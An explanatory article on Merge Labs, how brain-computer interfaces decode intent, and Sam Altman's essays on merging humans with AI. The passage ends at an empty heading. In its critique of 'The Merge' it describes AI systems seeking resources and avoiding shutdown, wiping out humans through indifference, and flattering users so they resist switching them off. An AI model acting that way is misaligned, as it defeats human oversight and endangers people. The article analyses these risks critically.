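# Merge Labs and Sam Altman's Turn to Brain-Computer Interfaces

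## Brain-computer interfaces and the idea of merging with AI

Merge Labs is a research company that wants to connect human brains to computers, and eventually to AI, without major surgery. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. One of its six co-founders is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

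That overlap raises the question of whether merging with AI would make people safer. OpenAI is trying to build machines that outperform people, while Merge Labs is trying to join people to machines. Some enthusiasts of this joining, known in Silicon Valley as "the Merge", hope it will keep humans relevant, or even safe, once AI overtakes them. If they are right, Merge Labs is working on part of the solution to a problem that OpenAI is helping to create, but a mistaken hope could make that problem seem closer to being solved than it is.

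OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) makes a more modest case, describing brain interfaces as a natural way for people to interact with AI. It lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The only safety it mentions is that of the device.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, backed the idea before Altman did and founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and has moved a computer cursor with his brain signals since 2024.

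### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) lets a person control a device with brain signals. The system measures the signals, decodes what the user intends, and passes the result to the device, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office technology assessment for Congress. Researchers have worked on BCIs since at least the early 1970s, and the first person received an implanted one in the late 1990s.

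*Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes each step in unusual detail. The participant, called T15, was a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He could no longer use his arms or legs or speak clearly. Surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that normally controls speech.

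The system first recorded electrical activity from neurons, which signal to one another with brief pulses called spikes. Each of its 256 electrodes picked up the voltage from the neurons close to it, and the system sampled that voltage 30,000 times a second. Every ten milliseconds, it computed two numbers for each electrode, or 512 in all. The first was how often the voltage crossed a set threshold, which suggests that a nearby neuron has fired. The second was how strong the signal was in the frequency range where spikes occur.

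The decoder then turns those 512 numbers into a direction and a speed. T15's decoder was a simple one:

v_t = α·v_(t−1) + (1 − α)·β·D·f_t

Here f_t is the list of 512 numbers at one moment and v_t is the cursor's velocity. D is a table of weights that converts brain activity into horizontal and vertical movement, and β sets the overall speed. α, which was about 0.9, carries over most of the cursor's previous velocity. A higher α makes the path smoother but the cursor slower to change direction.

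Nobody knows in advance which neurons in a given person will fire for "left", so the weights in D have to be estimated from that person's brain activity. The researchers showed T15 a ring of eight targets, lit one up, and asked him to attempt a movement as if pushing the cursor towards it. They assumed he intended to move straight at the lit target, and used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted this direction from his brain activity. At first the computer moved the cursor for him, and it handed over control as the decoder's predictions improved. T15 had full control after 34 seconds and hit his first target unaided at 40 seconds.

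The software used the result to move the cursor on the screen. A separate decoder detected attempted clicks, such as trying to close the right hand, and registered one only when at least 80% of its readings over 70 milliseconds agreed. T15 could see the cursor and correct its course, forming a feedback loop with the decoder. In later tests on a grid of squares, he picked the correct square in 93% of 1,263 trials.

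"Mind-reading" is a poor description of what the decoder did, because it was trained only on attempted movements and could extract only movement. T15 often said that he steered by "intuition" rather than by imagining his hand, but the decoder's output was still a velocity and a click.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same man went on to use his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. A speech decoder estimated which sounds he was trying to make, and a language model chose the most likely words. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with 6 or 7 through a human interpreter or a head-operated mouse, and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. This is strong evidence that an implant can change a disabled person's life, but it comes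 from one participant, who needed wires through his skin, a rack of computers beside him and about 20 minutes of set-up by carers each day.

Brain-computer interfaces already rely heavily on AI. OpenAI expects AI to do more by interpreting a user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". The drawback is that some of the output then comes from the model's predictions based on what people usually say.

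### Bandwidth

Bandwidth is how much usable information passes between brain and machine per second. The unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. BCI researchers usually score cursor control like this:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of targets on the screen. On T15's finer grid of 196 squares, each correct selection counted as about 7.6 bits. He averaged 2.90 bits per second, or roughly one correct selection every 2.6 seconds after subtracting mistakes. The best previously published result that Singer-Clark and colleagues cite is 4.16 bits per second, from a person with electrodes in the hand area of the motor cortex. They add that a participant in Neuralink's trial also outperformed T15, in unpublished results.

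The word "usable" matters in that definition because adding electrodes helps only if they carry information that a decoder can use. T15's electrodes produced about 7.7 million voltage readings a second, from which the system recovered about three bits of information about T15's intentions.

His speech decoder did better. It had a vocabulary of about 125,000 words, so each word could carry at most 17 bits, and 56 words a minute could carry at most about 16 bits per second. The true rate is well below that because words in a sentence are partly predictable.

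These rates are impressive for someone who cannot move, but they are low compared with what a healthy person can do. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. In one comparison, T15 did better on a grid of large squares with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, than with the implant. He managed 2.59 bits per second with his gaze and 1.67 with the neural cursor, though the cursor figure comes from sessions before the team had tuned it. On small squares he did much better with the implant, because gaze tracking was too imprecise.

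### Reading, writing and surgery

T15's electrodes only read brain activity. Doctors can already write to the brain too, meaning they change its activity from outside. In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a chosen region, and US regulators have approved this for Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. Stimulation through the scalp, with magnetic pulses or weak currents, avoids surgery, but Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, judge the evidence that it brings consistent, meaningful benefits to be limited. Some newer systems both read and write, detecting a harmful pattern of activity and stimulating in response. All of these treatments adjust how a circuit behaves, without delivering a fact or a sentence to the person's mind.

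So a device that only reads brain activity could let someone command an AI system by thought, but the answer would still arrive through the eyes and ears. Altman has suggested that this might be enough for him. In August 2025 he told reporters that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that "maybe I want read-only", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. His scientific co-founders have wider ambitions. One of them, Sumner Norman, told Core Memory that an interface should engage with a person's whole experience, "both input and output".

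BCIs also differ in how invasive they are, meaning how much surgery they require. The main options for reading, as Xu and colleagues compare them, look like this:

| Device | Where it sits | Finest detail | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating microelectrodes | Inside the cortex | 10–100 micrometres, enough for single neurons | Opening the skull, infection risk, signals that can fade as tissue reacts |
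| Surface electrodes | On the brain, above or below its outer membrane | Millimetres | Holes in the skull, and only shallow regions within reach |
| Stent electrodes | Inside a blood vessel | Millimetres | Long-term blood thinners, and a stent that doctors cannot take out again |
| Scalp cap (EEG) | Outside the head | Centimetres | Weak, blurred signals mixed with eye and muscle activity |

Distance and bone explain most of this pattern. A neuron's electrical signal fades quickly with distance, and the skull weakens and blurs what is left. *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* (Chetty, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports simultaneous recordings from a stent device and a scalp cap in one man. The stent's axis typically lies about 6 millimetres from the cortex, and scalp electrodes lie 14 to 20 millimetres away. Both devices detected his attempts to move his ankles, and the stent generally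 gave a stronger signal per channel in some frequency bands. Blinks and facial muscles disturbed the cap's recordings, while his heartbeat disturbed the stent's. Neither device could reliably distinguish his left ankle from his right. A single participant is limited evidence, and some of the researchers work for Synchron, which makes the stent, but the stent's stronger signal is what the physics would predict.

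Placing electrodes deeper gives a clearer signal but does more damage. Electrodes that pierce the cortex can cause scarring, which weakens the signals they pick up from neurons. Even so, more than 90% of the electrodes on each of T15's grids could still detect spikes over 19 months after surgery. Stents don't pierce the brain, but they can only go where there is a suitable vein. In *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, Chetty, Kacker and colleagues (2025) found that signals from stents were largely stable in five people over six months to a year.

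Coverage is a separate difficulty, because an electrode picks up only the neurons near it. A difference of a few millimetres in placement can determine what an implant is useful for. Almost all the information that steered T15's cursor came from one of his four electrode grids. A decoder trained on another grid alone pointed an average of 88 degrees away from the target, where guessing would give 90, yet that grid was one of the best for decoding speech. An interface for movement, speech, vision and memory would need electrodes in many places, and each extra site adds surgical risk. MRI scanners cover the whole brain without surgery, but they fill a room and take seconds to register a change.

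Trials of implants admit only people with severe disabilities, as GAO notes, because brain surgery is risky. A healthy person would face the same risks for much less benefit. Merge Labs hopes to avoid this trade-off by using ultrasound, which penetrates deep into tissue, and engineered proteins that make neural activity easier to detect.

### Three claims about merging

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people want, reliably and over the long term. The two are independent, so a very capable system could still pursue something its makers never intended.

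The Merge is a vaguer idea. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Arbaugh, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence "become one". Others use the term for anything from dependence on phones to direct brain links, and Altman used it as the title of a 2017 essay. People who talk about merging tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that people will connect their brains to AI, that connected people will keep pace with it, and that the connection will make AI safe.

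The claim about connection is the easiest to believe because a modest form of it is already true. T15's words passed through a language model before appearing on the screen. It is still uncertain whether healthy people will ever want the same. T15 went from about 7 words a minute to 56, but someone who can already talk would need a different reason to use such a device. Norman argues that restoring lost functions and adding new ones "live on a continuum", so medical devices will eventually lead to consumer ones. He may be right, but most of the technology Merge Labs needs does not yet exist in a form that doctors could use, and its founders expect the work to take many years.

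Keeping pace with AI is a much stronger claim. Alex Blania, who co-founded Merge Labs and runs World, an identity-verification project that Altman backs, wants a device that would help people imagine, create and understand more as AI advances, which faster output alone would not do. He told Core Memory that he considers it "equally important as AGI itself", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

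In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains her move to Conduit, a start-up training models to turn thoughts into text using sensors worn outside the head. She predicts that AI will stop being a coworker "that you desperately try to keep up with" and become an extension of the user. In her sketch of a morning in 2027, she puts on a headband and glances at some plots, and the headband turns her reactions into instructions for AI agents. She calls the sketch optimistic, but one of the agents in it has already been working on her research for more than a day. The headband saves her some typing but does not help her understand the results faster or notice a mistake the agent has missed.

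To keep pace with AI in a fuller sense, people would have to think better themselves, which probably requires writing to the brain in ways that nobody can yet do. The claim that people can keep pace is easier to support if the AI's abilities count as the user's own, but this assumes that the AI is doing what the user wants.

The safety claim depends on that assumption. A brain interface carries signals, but an AI system's goals depend mainly on how its developers build and train it. Connecting a person to a misaligned system would leave it misaligned, and if the interface could write to the brain as well as read from it, the system would gain a new way to influence the person. However, people who could express their intentions faster and more fully might be better at directing AI and at stopping it when it goes wrong. But they would have to recognise that something was going wrong, and the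 system would have to obey them.

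## Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge"

In December 2017, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage start-ups, and was also working on OpenAI, then two years old. Medium, an online publishing platform, invited him to write an essay, which he also posted on his own blog. In *The Merge*, Altman (2017) argued in about 600 words that humans would probably do best to merge with intelligent machines. Merge Labs appears to have taken its name from the essay, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Reportedly Launch Rival Brain-Chip Startup to Compete With Musk’s Neuralink*.

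Altman began with a popular guessing game in Silicon Valley about the year in which humans and machines will merge. He wrote that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. That range mixes two different events, since some people were guessing when humans would merge with machines and others when AI or a genetically enhanced species would overtake humans. Altman's own view was only that it would probably happen sooner than most people think.

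An older name for this event is the singularity, a term the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise in a 2005 book. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Altman suspected that people had stopped using the word partly because the prospect had started to feel uncomfortably real. The word also implied a single moment, while he expected a gradual process that would be hard to notice.

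### Whether the merge has begun

Altman believed the merge had begun a few years earlier. He wrote that phones told people what to do and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines decided what they thought. He added that no single person still understood the algorithms behind these products. He also described a loop in which AI changes people and people improve the AI, partly by giving it more computing power, which it uses to design better chips.

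These are odd examples for someone who recommends merging, because they suggest that its early effects were bad. Altman admitted that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet", and in a footnote he compared the capture of people's attention to a sugar epidemic. He was also angry and unhappy more often than before.

Alex Hudson (2017) replied on his blog on 7 December that none of this was a merge, because using a technology or deferring to it is just tool use. A laser measures a gap better than a tape, and many adults trust a calculator with sums they could not do themselves. He wrote that if tool use counts, the merge has already started in crows. He also thought many of the problems people blame on social media had been building for a long time.

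Hudson said he would look instead for technical progress made without human involvement, such as machines discovering new materials, getting more performance out of existing hardware or designing their own manufacturing methods. When he wrote, AI had contributed little to software or mathematics. It now writes a great deal of code and proves theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. But Hudson's list is a better test of whether AI is overtaking humans than of whether the two are merging, because it looks for machines that make discoveries without people.

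People's dependence on AI is a better argument for Altman's claim that the merge has begun. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, agrees with the claim and finds it alarming. Torres argues that students who hand their critical thinking to chatbots are building AI into their own minds, and that suddenly losing the AI might feel like a serious but reversible form of brain damage. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used AI to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. Many of them may have been thinking of the same few people, so this is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

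Altman wanted a merge to prevent a conflict between humans and AI. Whether such dependence would do that matters more to his argument than whether it counts as a merge, which is mostly a matter of definition.

### The argument for merging

Altman did not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Unless humans destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is smarter than they are.
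2. Humans and this AI will be like two species that both want to be dominant.
3. Only one species can be dominant, so they will come into conflict.
4. Humans can either merge with digital intelligence, or bring it into existence and then fade away.
5. So a merge is "probably our best-case scenario".

Altman was confident that superhuman AI would come because he believed that people eventually achieve whatever the laws of physics allow. He added that computing power and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially. Hudson replied in 2017 that general AI might be one year away or a thousand, since nobody knew how to build it. Events since then have favoured Altman. By July 2026 he was looking past superintelligence, and Fortune quoted him as saying that he was thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

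Something can be possible without being inevitable, because governments could forbid it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay sympathetic to merging, gives a reason to doubt they would succeed. Anyone can copy software for free, so a hard limit on AI would require governments to police its distribution everywhere or take control of the world's data centres. Altman also thought the process "probably cannot be stopped", yet he ended his essay by calling for worldwide coordination. These positions are consistent only if he thought governments could still influence how superhuman AI arrives.

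### Would AI compete for dominance?

The comparison with species is the weakest part of the argument. Animals compete because natural selection favoured ancestors that survived and reproduced. AI systems did not evolve this way, and their developers choose what to train them for. Altman made a similar point earlier in the essay, writing that algorithms optimise for whatever their creators tell them to. If so, an AI system would seek dominance only if its developers made it do so, deliberately or by accident.

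An AI could quite possibly harm humans by accident. Altman wrote that algorithms pursue their targets "in ways that no human could figure out", and a system with almost any demanding goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. He had made the argument about shutdown in 2015, when he wrote that survival would probably be a useful subgoal for many kinds of machine. At the time, he thought the most likely catastrophe was an AI that was indifferent to humans and wiped them out while pursuing something else. Arena's *The Silicon Man* compares this to people who destroy ant colonies to build houses, without having anything against ants.

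So humans could lose everything without a contest for dominance. In the essay, Altman imagined an AI concluding that the differences between humans and bonobos were barely worth discussing. Bonobos are endangered even though humans never fought them for control of the planet.

Which remedies make sense depends on where the danger comes from. If any two intelligent species are bound to fight, merging may be the only way to make peace. But if the danger comes from goals that developers instil by mistake, they could learn to instil better ones, or hold off until they know how. Altman's choice between merging and fading away leaves out both options. An AI system that helped people and had no goal of ruling them would neither merge with them nor replace them. Nobody knows how to guarantee such a system or a successful merge.

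Altman also treated AI as a single rival, but competing companies and countries are building many separate systems. A conflict could easily set one group of people and their AI against another. Merging would not prevent that, and it might make each side more dangerous.

### Would joining remove the conflict?

Altman's remedy was "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Its success depends almost entirely on the members caring about each other, which joining them together does not guarantee. Humans already belong to one species and still fight wars. If an AI system cared about people, most of the conflict between them would disappear without connecting it to anyone's brain. If it did not, connecting it to someone's brain would create one system with two sets of goals.

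If the human part of such a system wanted to abandon a plan and the AI part calculated that they should continue, one of them would have to prevail, and the faster and more capable part would have the advantage. The conflict would still exist, but inside the merged system, where other people would find it harder to see.

Altman's argument would be stronger if there were no separate AI for humans to conflict with. If superintelligence grew out of human minds, through enhancement or uploading (copying a mind into a computer), it would start with human wants. Musk seems to have had something like this in mind in April 2017, eight months before Altman's essay, when he tweeted that the aspiration for Neuralink was to "avoid AI becoming other" (Fortune, 2017).

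This version only works if human enhancement keeps up with AI, and the low bandwidth of T15's implant suggests that it has not. Human wants are also not an especially reassuring starting point, since humans have a much longer record of seeking dominance than machines do.

A merge would probably also leave some people out. Those who had merged might fight one another, or rule over those who had not. Altman wrote in 2015 that the first serious dangers from superhuman AI were likely to involve humans and AI working together, a description that also fits a merge gone wrong. Hyperdimensional supports the people developing this technology, but its main concern is whether anyone could opt out, and it doubts that market forces alone would make opting out possible.

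Altman wrote that a merge could take many forms. For example, people could plug electrodes into their brains, or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Close attachment to chatbots is already common. Torres cites a study by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers used AI for companionship, and another in which 28% of Americans reported an intimate or romantic relationship with AI.

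For Altman's purpose, though, the friendship has to be mutual. A user's affection gives the system behind the chatbot no reason to care about the user, but it makes the user easier to influence and less willing to switch the system off, especially since, as Torres argues, companies design chatbots to flatter. A one-sided friendship might end the conflict because humans had stopped resisting, which would be closer to fading away than to joining a team. If the chatbot did care about its users, ordinary friendship would be enough, and the case for electrodes would be much weaker.

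### The bootloader passage

In the essay's most disputed passage, Altman writes that without a successful merge, humans would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary tree branch". A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on and then has nothing more to do. Arena quotes an August 2014 tweet in which Musk had already used the metaphor, saying he hoped humans were not just a boot loader for digital superintelligence, but that this was "increasingly probable".

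The metaphor leaves the fate of humans unclear. A computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader, as Arena points out, and an evolutionary branch can survive for a long time beside a more successful one. Altman may have meant that humans would go extinct, or that they would still exist but no longer matter much.

In 2026 two articles accused Altman of wanting the human species to end. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* calls him a "pro-extinctionist", someone who thinks humanity should go extinct and give way to some kind of posthuman. It argues that the two species in the essay, humans and AI, can form one team only if they become one species. In its view, humans would have to become digital because AI cannot become biological. Digital people would no longer be *Homo sapiens*, so the species would end whether AI killed everyone or everyone merged with it. Torres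 makes a similar case in The Nation and predicts that a rich elite would keep the merge for itself.

Both articles rely heavily on what Altman told The New Yorker for Tad Friend's 2016 profile of him. He said that in the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, people would upload their brains to the cloud, and added, "I'd love that." He also said that any future without a merge would involve conflict: "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us".

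The essay is easier to read the other way, with fading away as the outcome Altman wanted to avoid and a successful merge as the alternative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) also reads it as a proposal for avoiding a "Terminator future", but then compares the result to the Borg, the race of cyborgs in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets.

Truthdig's argument works only if uploading is the only real form of merging. Truthdig reasonably dismisses friendship with a chatbot as no true merge, but it gives no comparable reason to dismiss electrodes. T15 has electrodes in his brain and is still human. Truthdig and Torres also stretch Altman's line about enslavement by presenting it as his prediction for people whom a merge leaves out. He was describing a world in which no merge happens.

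The critics have a stronger case about where merging might eventually lead. Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants, and he was plainly enthusiastic about uploading. If everyone uploaded themselves, *Homo sapiens* would have no living members. Some people would call that extinction, while others would say that everyone had survived in a new form, provided an upload is the same person and not a copy. Altman does not discuss this question in the essay.

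The essay also does not mention people who would refuse to merge or could not afford to. A merge need not include everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* sketches an optimistic future in which humans and AI systems live together peacefully for a while and only some of them merge. Altman may have had something similar in mind, but "we" in his essay always means the whole species, so Torres is right to ask who would own the computers and who would get in. Altman tweeted in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", rather than entities to replace them, but Torres does not believe this statement of intent.

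### What else Altman said before 2025

Altman was interested in merging humans with machines before he co-founded OpenAI. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that the most optimistic way to live with it was some version of a "human/machine merge". In 2016 he told The New Yorker that the merge had begun and that "we need to level up humans".

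Altman took his best-known personal step towards uploading in 2018. Nectome, a start-up backed by Y Combinator, planned to connect terminally ill customers to life support, anaesthetise them and pump embalming chemicals through the arteries in their necks. This would kill them but preserve their brains, possibly for centuries, in the hope that someone could later upload the contents. *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (Donnelly, 2018) reported a price of $10,000 and 25 paying customers, including Altman. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he told MIT Technology Review.

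Altman had paid Nectome a deposit for a service that was not yet on sale, as Korosec (2018) explained in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*. The company was offering to preserve the brain, and uploading it depended on technology that did not exist. Truthdig and Torres both write that he signed up to have his brain digitised or uploaded, which makes the arrangement sound more definite than it was.

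Altman later invested in Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Neuralink's *Series C Funding Round Announcement* (2021) lists him among the individual investors in a $205 million round but does not give the size of his stake. Neuralink planned to start with a 1,024-channel device for people with paralysis. Its long-term aims were to reduce the risk that AI poses to humanity and to build a "whole brain interface" that would connect biological and artificial intelligence more closely. Altman was backing Musk's version of the merge more than four years before he launched a competitor. The investment does not prove that he shared Musk's view of safety, since he may simply have expected Neuralink to do well.

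By 2023 Altman was talking about devices that would not need surgery. In October he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an external device would at some point be able to read a person's internal monologue, according to DailyAI's *Sam Altman* (2023). He imagined words appearing in the user's field of vision in response. Vance wrote in Core Memory in January 2026 that Altman had been talking to him for at least three years about a secret search for a new kind of external BCI. By that account, the search had begun by early 2023, months before the Rogan interview and while Altman was still praising the idea of a merge mostly in general terms.

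## Brain interfaces in "The Gentle Singularity", June 2025

By June 2025 Altman had apparently been looking for an external BCI for more than two years, yet his next major essay on AI barely mentioned the technology. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), a post of nearly 2,000 words on his personal blog, describes how superintelligence would arrive and what living through it would feel like. Only two short passages discuss merging, which Altman no longer presents as humanity's best hope.

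### A takeoff that feels manageable

Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning that AI had begun the rapid, self-reinforcing improvement that leads to superintelligence. He thought the least likely part of the work was over, because researchers had found the insights behind models such as GPT-4 and o3. He said agents that could do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that could "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He was right about 2026, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have proved theorems that people had tried and failed to prove.

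Altman expected three feedback loops to drive the takeoff:

- AI speeds up AI research. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, progress would obviously look very different. Altman called the current stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people still do part of the work.
- AI makes money, which pays for more data centres, which run more AI.
- Robots build robots. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots and chips.

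Altman thought even changes this large would feel gentle because people quickly get used to things. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a novel. He also pointed to the exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

Altman is right that the curve is smooth. If an ability doubles every year, then at any moment it is 32 times what it was five years earlier and will be 32 times greater five years later. Those ratios never change, so there is no point where the curve suddenly turns upwards. But each year's gain is as large as all the previous gains combined, and people's ability to adapt probably does not double every year, so change can still outpace them.

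In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long newsletter reply, Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He wrote that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or to a competitor that is sufficiently more capable than they are. He was also unimpressed by Altman's assurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. People plausibly did all that in 10,000 BCE, and he thought the assurance amounted to predicting that people will be alive. That is a little unfair, because Altman's next paragraph predicts that the decade will probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before". But Mowshowitz is right that Altman gives no reason to expect people to survive, which all of the essay's gentle predictions depend on.

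James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, was more sympathetic. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he noted that important technologies have usually taken a while to leave the laboratory and raise productivity, which gives people time to adjust. But he doubted Altman's dates because, apart from heavy investment and chief executives' statements, he saw no sign of a short timeline in economic data, business adoption or the markets. The mathematical results of 2026 count in favour of Altman's dates, although a proof is not the broad economic effect that Pethokoukis was looking for.

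### "Plug in" and "the merge happens slowly"

Altman mentions BCIs while imagining what people will have discovered by 2035. He wrote that they might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next, or go from a major breakthrough in materials science to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next year". He expected many people to choose to live much as before, but wrote that "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'".

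Altman uses BCIs, like space colonies, to illustrate how fast research might move. The word "true" implies that existing devices do not qualify, and their bandwidth is indeed low. T15, for example, steered his cursor at about three bits per second. Altman does not explain what people would plug into, whether they would need surgery, or whether the device would write to the brain as well as read from it. Fiona Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, a report for the technology site TechRepublic, took him to mean implants like Neuralink's, which was a natural guess, although he never mentions an implant.

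In this passage, AI accelerates science, science produces new materials, and the materials make good BCIs possible. This order matters more than the type of device, because an interface produced by very advanced AI would come too late to help people through the most dangerous part of the transition.

The other passage is a single clause three sentences later. Altman wrote that, from a "relativistic perspective", "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". The phrase "relativistic perspective" refers back to his opening line, which placed humanity "past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. According to general relativity, someone crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at that moment. This fits Altman's claim that the singularity will seem ordinary from the inside,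 but it is an odd image for reassuring people, because someone who has crossed the horizon cannot get out again.

Altman does not define "the merge" in this essay. The meaning he used in 2017, which counted phones and search engines, fits better than plugging in to a brain-computer interface. He describes the merge as slow, but in the BCI passage the interfaces appear within a year of the breakthrough that makes them possible. Plugging in had also not started for healthy people and would involve only volunteers, while the merge he described in 2017 had been going on for years and included nearly everyone. On that reading, people who choose to live "in much the same way" may be merging too, without having decided to.

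Mowshowitz doubted that people would have much choice about plugging in. He compared refusing to living without a phone or a computer, "only vastly more so", in a world where machines also compete for people's jobs. He then questioned this comparison, because if AI working alone does every job better, people who stay unplugged may not lose much, and the jobs that require a human might require an unplugged one.

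Mowshowitz's main objection to merging comes from chess. For a short time after computers began beating humans, a human and a computer working together could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the human added nothing. He thinks the same thing is happening in other fields, including medical diagnosis, where he suspects that doctors who overrule the AI already do more harm than good. People still play chess against each other, but they have to do it without computer help or the game loses its point.

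This is a good argument against the hope that merged people will keep pace with AI, but it has two gaps. The chess teams consisted of a person consulting a program, so they do not show what would happen if a device improved the person's own thinking, though nobody knows how to build one. Chess also has a fixed goal. When people have to decide what an AI system should be trying to achieve, their preferences are part of the answer, however well the AI can calculate. The argument also doesn't quite answer Altman's essay, because he never claims in it that people who plug in will outperform AI, and he gives no other reason for plugging in.

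### Alignment first, then wide access

Near the end of the essay, Altman turned to the "serious challenges" and proposed a plan in two steps, which he introduced as something the best path "might be":

1. Solve the alignment problem, so that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term".
2. Then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

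BCIs appear in neither step, though it would not have been hard to include them. Altman could have argued that a direct link to the brain would let AI systems learn what people want, or that it would give ordinary people better access to superintelligence.

Jackson found it unclear whether Altman thought these problems had to be solved before companies pushed on with superintelligence. The text supports her doubt. Altman uses the word "then" to place wide distribution after alignment, but he does not say that anyone should stop building if alignment turns out to be hard, or who would decide that it had been solved. He had also already announced that the takeoff was under way. Hundreds of millions of people were relying on ChatGPT every day, and he warned that a small misalignment multiplied across that many users could do a great deal of harm.

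Mowshowitz summarized the plan as solving alignment and then muddling through. He complained that Altman offered no method for the first step and left the hard questions for society to answer. He also called the plan contradictory, asking how individual users can have much freedom if every system acts on what people collectively want.

The complaint about method is fair, even for a short essay, because everything else in the plan depends on that step. The charge of contradiction is too strong. Altman wanted users to have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on", which is roughly how laws work, and people living under laws are still free to disagree. But he did not explain how billions of people with conflicting interests would set those bounds. Mowshowitz pointed out that Altman did not start that conversation, even though he wrote that the sooner the world starts it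 the better.

### What changed after 2017

The differences from Altman's 2017 essay are easiest to see side by side:

| | "The Merge" (2017) | "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What is merging for? | Preventing a conflict between humans and AI over dominance | Altman gives no purpose; BCIs are one possible fruit of faster science |
| Do people need it to survive? | Probably, since the alternative is to "fade" | No; people who decline live much as before |
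| Who merges? | "We", the whole species | "At least some people" plug in |
| When? | It has already begun, and will probably go further sooner than most people think | It "happens slowly"; good BCIs might exist by 2035 |
| How does it relate to alignment? | Altman does not discuss alignment, and hopes for "one team" whose members care about each other | Alignment is a separate problem, and comes first |

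The most important change is in the last row. In 2017, Altman relied on a merge to put humans and AI on the same side. In 2025, he wanted developers to make AI care about what people want, whether or not anyone connected a brain to it. If they succeed, humans and AI will have little left to fight over, and merging can be a matter of personal preference. This is a better argument than the old one, but it no longer treats merging as a fallback, and "The Gentle Singularity" offers no other plan if developers fail to solve alignment.

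It is hard to tell how far Altman had changed his mind, because he was also writing for a different purpose. Pethokoukis read the essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade people, by someone who was "hardly a disinterested observer". He saw it as a reply to growing anxiety about AI, including warnings of mass unemployment from Dario Amodei, who runs the rival Anthropic. He guessed that Altman knew of a Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. If Pethokoukis is right, Altman had an obvious reason to leave out the bootloader, because telling people to merge with machines or fade away would not have calmed a nervous public.

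A later remark suggests that Altman's private hopes were still large. Truthdig quotes him telling The New Yorker in 2026 that his "definition of winning is that people crazy uplevel", and that the "insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us". "All of us" is much more ambitious than the 2025 essay's "at least some people", and "uplevel" echoes his 2016 call to level up humans. Truthdig takes the remark to mean that everyone should become a digital mind, which is more than Altman said. It also argues that he expects AI and merged people to enslave everybody else, but it leaves out the 2025 essay, in which people who don't plug in carry on with their lives.

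### Social media feeds as misaligned AI

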